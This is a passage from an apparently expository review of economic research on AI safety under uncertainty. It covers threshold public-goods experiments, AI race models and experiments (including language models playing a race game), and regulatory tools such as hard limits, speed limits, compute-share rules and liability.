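Players in those experiments knew the odds for every possible threshold. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, also ran a version in which players didn't know these odds. They divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total missed the threshold, each player lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

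Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. For the last ten, a student who didn't know the purpose of the task had distributed 52 balls among the same 13 values however they liked. A draw from those balls set the threshold, and even the experimenters didn't know the odds.

| What players knew | Average group total | Lowest and highest totals | Groups reaching €100 | Groups reaching €120 |
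|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold (€120) | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The odds | €101 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Only the range | €83 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The groups with an ambiguous threshold did worst, but the evidence that ambiguity was the cause is weak. The €18 gap between the last two rows is about 1.6 times its standard error. In a regression that controls for each group's first proposals and first-round contributions, the effect of ambiguity is smaller and not significant. That regression may understate the effect, because ambiguity could have reduced first-round contributions. Half of the groups facing ambiguity contributed at least €12 in that round, compared with 80 percent of the others, and groups that started low tended to stay low. Afterwards, 40 percent of players facing ambiguity said they had invested less than planned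 because others invested little, compared with 25 percent of players who knew the odds and 3 percent of those who knew the threshold.

The rule for worst-case planning also predicts that ambiguity would lower contributions here, but only because the range goes so high. The student could have put nearly all the balls on €240, which a group can reach only by giving up everything it has. A player who plans for that case gives nothing and keeps at least €4. If the top of the range were low enough to be worth reaching, the same rule would favour contributing. In the example with five developers, players who plan for a requirement of 30 units treat it as a known threshold, so doing six units each is an equilibrium again, however wide the range. Doing nothing is still an equilibrium, so they would have to trust each other. No experiment here tests an ambiguous threshold whose worst case is low enough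 to be worth reaching, so the result of Dannenberg and colleagues can't show whether ambiguity would raise or lower safety work among developers who believe that enough of it would definitely succeed.

People may also misjudge an uncertain threshold even when they know the odds. Dannenberg and colleagues review older experiments in which people harvested a shared resource of uncertain size. The more uncertain its size, the more likely people were to overestimate it and take too much. Developers with the same bias would think the danger threshold is further away than the evidence supports.

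### Early warnings

If uncertainty about a threshold's location prevents cooperation, better measurement might restore it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people in groups of six, using the same ten-round game with $40 each. Some groups unexpectedly learned at the start of round 6 that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed.

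| Threshold | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The wider warning had no clear effect. The precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success also rose, from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups per condition this increase was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning reached $132, the total that would have made them completely safe, although on average the ten groups were about $1.30 per player short of that total.

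That seemingly careless behavior is close to what self-interested players would do in this game, because they keep whatever they don't contribute. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that individually rational players would stop at a total of about $125, leaving a 30 percent chance of disaster.

Their calculations also change how to interpret the 42 percent. In this game, full safety under the widest range costs everything the players have, so even a fully cooperative group would stop at $107 and accept a 56 percent chance of disaster. Groups facing that range contributed nearly as much, about nine times the $11 predicted for self-interested players, so cooperation didn't collapse as it did among the poker-chip players. Most of the extra danger came from the cost of insuring against every possible threshold, and fully cooperative players would have faced almost as much.

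A warning can also reveal that staying safe will be difficult. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later experiment with 750 people in groups of five, with 25 groups per condition and 40 tokens per player. When the threshold was 100 tokens, groups that knew only that it was between 50 and 150 contributed about as much as groups that knew it exactly, and 80 percent of them reached it, compared with all of the groups that knew it. Uncertainty did more damage when the threshold was 150, with 28 percent of uncertain groups reaching it, compared with 64 percent of those that knew it. Knowing the threshold is therefore not enough for cooperation if staying safe requires large contributions.

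Other groups began with the range from 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They sharply increased their contributions, but only 28 and 36 percent of them, respectively, reached 150 tokens, which was not significantly better than groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start. One reason is that the warning came late. Five players can contribute at most 100 tokens in five rounds, so a group that had contributed 50 by the halfway point could reach 150 only if everyone contributed the maximum in every remaining round. Developers who plan to become careful once the danger is clear could run into the same problem.

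### Cliffs inside race models

In race models like that of Fudenberg and Koh, a known hazard rate is equivalent to an unknown threshold with known odds. If the hazard rate at technology level z is λ(z), the probability that the threshold lies beyond level x is

exp(−∫₀ˣ λ(z) dz).

If the hazard is a constant 1 percent per step, the threshold is on average 100 steps away, however far the firms have already gone. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the first 100 steps, the hazard after x safe steps is 1/(100 − x). It starts at 1 percent and rises to 2 percent after 50 steps and 10 percent after 90.

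Because of this equivalence, firms that are unsure of a constant hazard rate face an average hazard that falls with each safe step. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 percent per step, so the average hazard starts at 1 percent. After 100 safe steps, the lower rate is much more likely and the average has fallen to about 0.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never falls as technology advances, so their results on when firms stop do not cover this case. The falling hazard gives firms a growing reason to continue, just as safe rounds made Bayesian developers less careful in the repeated race.

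Static race models can be read in the same way, with the survival probability q(s) as the probability that the required level of care is s or lower. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, survival has probability s, which under this reading means that the required level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

In the worked model, suppose the loser's stake b is 0, and the winner's AI is safe if its safety effort s reaches a required level and causes a disaster otherwise. If the required level is equally likely to be anywhere from L to H, the relative slope between those limits is 1/(s − L), and two developers settle at s = (2 + L)/3 or at H, whichever is lower.

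| Required safety effort | Equilibrium effort | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 33% |

This race also has a dividing line, at a width of 0.5, but effort doesn't collapse beyond it. Moderate uncertainty makes developers more careful than they would be if they knew the requirement, because each wants to be sure of keeping the prize if it wins. They start to risk disaster only when making sure of safety would slow them down too much. This happens at a smaller width when there are more rivals, about 0.38 with five developers. In that case, the range from 0.25 to 0.75 leads to an effort of 0.67 and a 17 percent chance of disaster.

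If the danger threshold could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, developers who plan for the worst case would choose 0.9 and avoid disaster. If the range extends to 1, they end up with nothing in the worst case whatever they choose, so planning for it doesn't help them decide.

The outcomes differ from those in the laboratory because nobody in this race can free-ride. A developer that skimps on safety endangers its own prize, and with b at 0 it gains nothing from a rival's care. In the threshold experiments, players share the benefit of every contribution, and there is no prize for finishing first. Those experiments are a better guide to decisions where the result depends on everyone's combined restraint, such as a joint slowdown or funding for shared safety research.

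Even there, the laboratory dividing line may be in the wrong place for AI. A lead in the race is valuable, which makes restraint less attractive. In the example with five developers, if one unit less restraint also improved a developer's prospects by 1, the line would fall from a width of 10 to 5. But the students stood to lose only €15, whereas a developer might lose everything it has, which would move the line to a greater width. The experiments support the existence of a line, but they can't show which side of it AI developers are on.

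### An AI race at three levels of risk

One experiment does include a prize for finishing first, but it has no hidden threshold. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online played companies in a race that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

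The instructions gave players this formula, including the maximum, and the screen showed each player's current risk in every round. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a known risk function.

Players responded weakly to the maximum risk. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time when the maximum was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Over a race of average length, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe earn an average of 61 points at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. A theoretical model in the paper predicts almost no unsafe play at the highest risk if players strongly favour strategies that score well.

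Even the difference between the lowest risk and the other two is uncertain. The experimenters added the 10 percent condition after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk has no significant effect.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, players who were further ahead tended to choose the unsafe move less often, but this association was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The experimenters had not planned either analysis in advance.

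*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same race and compared their choices with the human data. The prompts also stated the maximum risk. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models. Each model mostly kept to a narrow range of behaviour, whereas people varied from almost always safe to almost always unsafe.

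Some of the models responded to the risk more than people did. For two of the Gemini models, the stated risk level best predicted the next move, while for people the rival's last move did. But a low rate of unsafe play doesn't show that a model has weighed the risk correctly. Pham and colleagues tested how well a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Showing it the immediate consequences of each move, without changing the game, raised its rate of unsafe play from 52 to 61 percent.

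## Setting rules before the risk function is known

A regulator that wants developers to take more care usually knows less about the technology than they do, but it can still limit how far or how fast they go, or how they divide their computing power. Economists have worked out which limits do best when the risk is unknown. A regulator may need to know little about the risk function to do as well as possible within a budget, but it needs to know much more to promise a particular level of safety.

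### A hard limit

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A firm can raise the technology's level, meaning the amount of research or deployment, but can't lower it. The firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, for example because it bears only part of any harm. Both learn as the level rises, but the firm learns more, and the regulator can't see what the firm has learned.

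The regulator sets a tax or subsidy for each level at which the firm might stop, and can revise them as it learns. It assigns a probability to the technology being harmful, but not to what the firm might discover or when. It therefore judges each rule by the lowest expected payoff to society across all the ways the firm could learn. The regulator thus applies maxmin reasoning to the firm's learning, whereas the maxmin developers discussed earlier applied it to the risk function.

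The best rule charges the firm nothing extra for going further, up to a hard limit. The limit is the level at which the regulator would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The regulator raises the limit as it becomes more optimistic and lowers it as it becomes more pessimistic.

The proof first considers the case where the firm learns nothing the regulator doesn't know. No rule could then do better than direct control by the regulator, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. The hard limit always does at least as well as direct control. If the firm reaches the limit, the result is the same. If the firm stops earlier, its private information must be discouraging, and the more cautious regulator would also have stopped if it had seen that information.

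This argument depends on the zero marginal tax. A tax on each increase could make the firm stop when the regulator would want it to continue, and a subsidy could keep the firm going after bad news. Some rules that subsidise progress up to the same limit offer the same guarantee. But Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among rules that don't switch back and forth between taxing and subsidising, these never do better than the plain limit and sometimes do worse. (In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 version, where the regulator also values revenue, the best rule adds a one-off fee for taking part.)

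Real regulators already use similar rules. Drug companies test new medicines in successively larger trials, and the UK's financial regulator proposed "regulatory sandboxes" in 2015, where firms try new products on a limited scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite criticism that some financial regulators began promoting the firms in their sandboxes, a kind of subsidy they warn against, based on their results.

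### Weak optimism

The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which a firm learns enough to want to continue but not enough to persuade a regulator with the same information. As an example that is not from their paper, suppose releasing a product is worth 1 to society if it is beneficial and −4 if it is harmful. The firm gets the same benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm. It therefore wants to release the product if the chance of harm is 50 percent or less, while the regulator's threshold is 20 percent. Both initially estimate the chance of harm at 60 percent, so without more information the firm holds back.

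Now suppose the firm runs a test that detects a harmful product one time in three and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the firm's estimate of the probability that the product is harmful falls to 50 percent, just low enough for it to release the product. The firm releases the product 80 percent of the time, and half of those releases are harmful. Society's expected payoff falls from 0 to −1.2, even though the test is not rigged and the firm interprets the result correctly.

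Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst way for a firm to learn is to either find proof of harm at each level or become just confident enough to continue. If the possible harm grows without bound relative to the benefit as the technology advances, and the regulator doesn't know the firm's preferences either, then no rule without a hard limit can guarantee society any minimum expected payoff. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern of learning natural for rare and extreme harms such as an AI catastrophe, because every period without a disaster makes the firm more confident. The Bayesian developers in the repeated race became less careful for the same reason.

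The guarantee can require society to give up a large benefit. If the test in the example were perfect, the firm would release only a beneficial product, and society's expected payoff would be 0.4. The hard limit prevents this release because the regulator still puts the chance of harm at 60 percent. The regulator can't rely on the firm's claim about the quality of the test, since a firm with the weak test would make the same claim.

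The regulator can loosen the limit by learning more itself. If independent testing lowered its estimate to 10 percent, it would allow the release, and society's expected payoff would be at least 0.5 whatever the firm knew. The rule therefore works better when the regulator has its own experts.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that a regulator has no reason to abandon the rule halfway. If the firm stops early, the regulator can infer that stopping was right. If the firm reaches the limit and asks to go further, it may be only weakly optimistic. When the technology has a finite number of levels, no other rule with the same guarantee has this property.

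### Why the limit becomes a speed limit

In that model, the firm and the regulator learn only when the level of the technology rises. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), they also learn by waiting. The best guarantee then comes from a separate limit for each period, which the regulator revises as it learns. The rule is a speed limit because the technology can't shrink, so the most it can grow in a period is the gap between its current level and that period's limit.

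To see why time matters, suppose the regulator in the example puts the chance of harm at 15 percent. With a single period, it would allow the release, which has an expected value of 0.25. Now suppose the payoffs recur in a second period, and everyone will know by then whether the product is harmful, even if nobody has used it. Releasing now is worth 0.5 over the two periods, while waiting and releasing only a beneficial product is worth 0.85. The regulator should therefore block the release in the first period and allow it in the second if the product proves beneficial.

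The firm may also choose to move slower than the limit allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never makes the regulator worse off on average. A firm that holds back can keep the technology small if bad news arrives later. The regulator is more cautious than the firm, so it values that option at least as much as the firm does.

A technology can also become safer over time, for example through safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to this case and find that a speed limit is still best, but the regulator must account for how quickly the danger falls. They assume the regulator knows this rate.

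### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

Gan studies a regulator that doesn't know how quickly safety research reduces danger. The regulator promises that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no AI milestone will arrive more than a year late. That is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leading lab stopped. The regulator must keep both promises at every level of research productivity it can't rule out.

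A single lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, development takes 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example. The hazard rate is

(h + k × pace) × exp(−S),

where h is the hazard of running the current model, k is the hazard of each unit of progress to a stronger one, and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. That stock grows each month by

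0.086 × a × y.

Here a is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's fitted value, so a = 1 means the fitted value is correct. The multiplier y depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety research. It is 1 at the usual 5 percent and rises only to 2.74 at 100 percent, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns.

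Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.049. To reduce the hazard by that factor, S must reach the natural logarithm of 57, or about 4.05. At the fitted productivity, S grows by 0.236 a month if the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, so reaching that level takes 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, so the lab cannot keep both promises under any rule if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. Even this minimum leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

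Gan then describes a policy that does leave enough, called "learn-then-replay". The lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year while capability stands still. It then follows the same development path it would have followed at full speed, but a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

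Learn-then-replay satisfies both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, 21 percent above the minimum of 0.57. Most of the gap arises because the minimum includes only the hazard of running the final model. Moving to that model adds an equal hazard, which doubles the total, so the lab needs enough knowledge to halve it once more. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

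| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Policy | Loss of services over five years | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | None keeps both promises | – | – |
| 0.69 | Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare computing power with customers | 4.1% | 8% |

At full speed and the fitted productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The 13 percent loss of services includes everything customers would have received in the first 30 months.

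Maxmin developers stopped safety work when they feared it would achieve little, but the regulator responds to the same fear by requiring more safety research, because it has promised to keep risk from exceeding a fixed ceiling. It can keep that promise unless the research might be so unproductive that no amount would be enough.

The ceiling alone guarantees only that the total chance of catastrophe is at most about 77 percent, which is what it would be if the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months. The 8 percent figure is much lower because the hazard under learn-then-replay reaches the ceiling only at the end.

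### How much the numbers depend on judgement

Gan's figures are not estimates of real risks. The timetable, the 75 percent risk and the year's delay are based on the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgements, as is the fitted productivity described earlier. Gan also assumes other inputs, such as that three quarters of the full-speed danger lies in the second half of the capability range.

The minimum of 0.57 is sensitive to the level of danger unless the regulator changes the ceiling too. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed the same. Gan's formula would then give a minimum productivity of about 0.35. (Gan reports that the minimum doesn't change with the level of danger, but that is because the ceiling in those calculations falls in proportion to the hazard.)

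Learning first also depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of those lessons were lost as capability rose, learn-then-replay would need about 2.2 times the minimum productivity, which is more than the fitted value. If later models also made safety research three times as productive, a year-long pause would reduce total risk most if it began around month 9. But the lab can't wait if the hazard would exceed the ceiling first. In this last case, Gan finds that no start date for the pause meets the original ceiling.

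The regulator could instead fix how the lab divides its computing power. This makes the dates predictable but lets the risk vary with productivity. Under a ceiling, the dates vary instead. The ceiling Gan simulates delays AI by 12 months at the fitted productivity, by 25 months at half that value and by 52 months at a quarter. One proposal for fixed shares, which sets minimums for customers and safety research, delays AI by 12 months at any productivity. But if safety research achieved nothing, this proposal would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer running dangerous models.

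### Minimax regret

A regulator choosing fixed shares must commit before it knows how well safety research works. It could use minimax regret, which means choosing the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. A rule's regret is the gap between its result and the best available result, given how things turned out.

Suppose rule A leaves a 20 percent risk if safety research works well and 70 percent if it works badly, while rule B leaves 40 and 60 percent. If research works well, B is 20 points worse than A, and if it works badly, A is 10 points worse than B. Minimax regret therefore selects A. A regulator that looked only at the worst case would select B, because B's risk is then 60 percent rather than 70. Minimax regret is less influenced by situations in which every rule does badly.

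*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* applies this method to the same kind of lab. The regulator considers 13 versions of safety research, which differ in productivity and in how well early knowledge protects later models, among other things. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months at full speed, and no milestone may be more than a year late. The regulator chooses constant shares that meet these limits in all 13 versions.

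In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, the chosen rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule for that version, so the regulator loses almost nothing by committing early. For a given rule, the development dates and the cost to customers are the same in all ten versions, so the regulator knows in advance which rules have an acceptable cost. Changes in productivity also barely affect the ranking of those rules.

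Committing early causes more regret when safety work might also advance capability, as better methods for getting a model to follow instructions might. If it does, milestones arrive sooner and customers give up less than the regulator planned for. A regulator who knew this would require more safety research, but one who doesn't know can't, because customers would give up too much under the larger safety share if the work turned out not to advance capability. The largest regret is then 5.9 points, assuming the lab can give customers the computing power it no longer needs for research once development ends. Learning whether safety work advances capability would eliminate this regret, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

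This need not conflict with Gan's result on ceilings, where everything depends on productivity. A regulator that promises a ceiling has to know whether it can be met, while one that minimises regret promises only to do nearly as well as its budget allows. The outcome may still be very bad. The rule chosen here leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe if the danger continues after the development period, but its regret in that case is small because no constant rule within the budget would have done much better.

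Requiring constant shares may also do more harm than ignorance does. When the safety technology is known, the best constant rule paid for by customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. A rule that costs customers the same but puts more computing power into safety research early on lowers it to 51 percent.

Enforcing any fixed share for safety research requires a way to tell it from capability research. Anthropic estimated that safety received about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of 2026, but the estimate relied on best-effort labels. A company could meet a larger quota partly by relabelling existing work.

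### Liability when the odds are ambiguous

Courts can influence developers by making them pay for harm afterwards, without setting limits in advance. Under strict liability, developers pay for the damage from any accident they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the court requires. In the standard theory, both rules can lead developers to take efficient care if they know the probability of an accident and can afford the damages. Care is efficient when a little more would cost as much as the damage it prevented.

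Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, consider injurers who don't fully trust their estimate of the probability of an accident. They extend a 2007 model by Joshua Teitelbaum, in which only the injurer can take care, by letting the victim take care too. Their injurers have neo-additive preferences, so they give extra weight to the best outcome, where no accident happens, and to the worst, where they pay for a large loss.

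In one of their examples, taking care x costs x², and each unit of care by either side reduces the damage by one unit. Efficient care is π/2, where π is the probability of an accident. Under strict liability, the injurer chooses

x = (δα + (1 − δ)π) / 2,

where δ is how little it trusts its estimate and α is its pessimism. It takes too much care if α is greater than π and too little if α is smaller. The table uses π = 0.2 and, for the last two rows, δ = 0.5.

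| Injurer | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trusts its estimate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Complete pessimist | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Complete optimist | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Under negligence, all three meet the court's standard of 0.10 because doing so removes their liability. That much care would cost the optimist 0.01, but it would put its expected cost at about 0.10 if it took less. It would ignore the standard only if it put less than about 5 percent weight on its estimate. Chakravarty and Kelsey conclude that negligence copes better with ambiguity, especially since people often like ambiguity when they face unlikely events or losses.

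This conclusion depends on the court knowing the right standard. Chakravarty and Kelsey assume that the court knows the probability of an accident even though the injurer doesn't, which is reasonable if the court has records of many similar accidents. No court has such records for an AI catastrophe. If the court underestimated the danger, developers could meet its standard and still take far too little care. Strict liability doesn't require the court to set a standard, but like the damage taxes discussed earlier, it works poorly when developers are optimistic or can't pay. Both rules are better suited to smaller accidents that a company and its victims would survive.

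Care in this model also reduces the size of the damage, whereas safety effort in a race changes the probability of a disaster. Chakravarty and Kelsey model care this way because they doubt that someone who doesn't know the probability of an accident could know how care changes it. They expect most of their results to have counterparts when care changes the probability. But a developer choosing its safety effort has to judge how that effort changes the probability, and they doubt that people can make that judgement.

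Not all economists favour negligence under ambiguity. *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity* (Franzoni, 2015) models injurers and victims who may both dislike risk and ambiguity, and finds that strict liability is sometimes better. In this model, the two kinds of aversion affect the best rule in similar ways if more care also makes harm more predictable. The theorems on prevention have a similar condition, that effort narrows the gap between the candidate risks.

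### The missing rival

None of these regulators faces developers who react to each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that an arms race could be one reason their firm is so willing to take risks, but they treat that willingness as fixed. Both of Gan's studies of regulation model the rival as a deadline that stays the same whatever the lab does. The liability models include a victim but no competitor. Gan's race among three labs includes rivals but holds safety effort fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same model of AI development to agreements between countries.

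The worked model illustrates what a regulator could miss. When D = 1, a = 3 and b = 0, two unregulated developers each choose an effort of 0.42, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Suppose a regulator makes one of them raise its effort to 0.9 but has no power over the other. The unregulated developer now wins 80 percent of the time. It raises its own effort to about 0.60, because it has less to fear from such a slow competitor, and the chance of disaster falls to 13.5 percent. A regulator that ignored the unregulated developer would have expected it to fall to 6.5 percent.

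This rival chooses only once and can't respond to a pause as it happens. A real rival might speed up to take advantage of the pause, or slow down too, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model when they see each other's progress. Gan's regulator would have less than a year to spare if the rival sped up, and more than a year if it slowed down.
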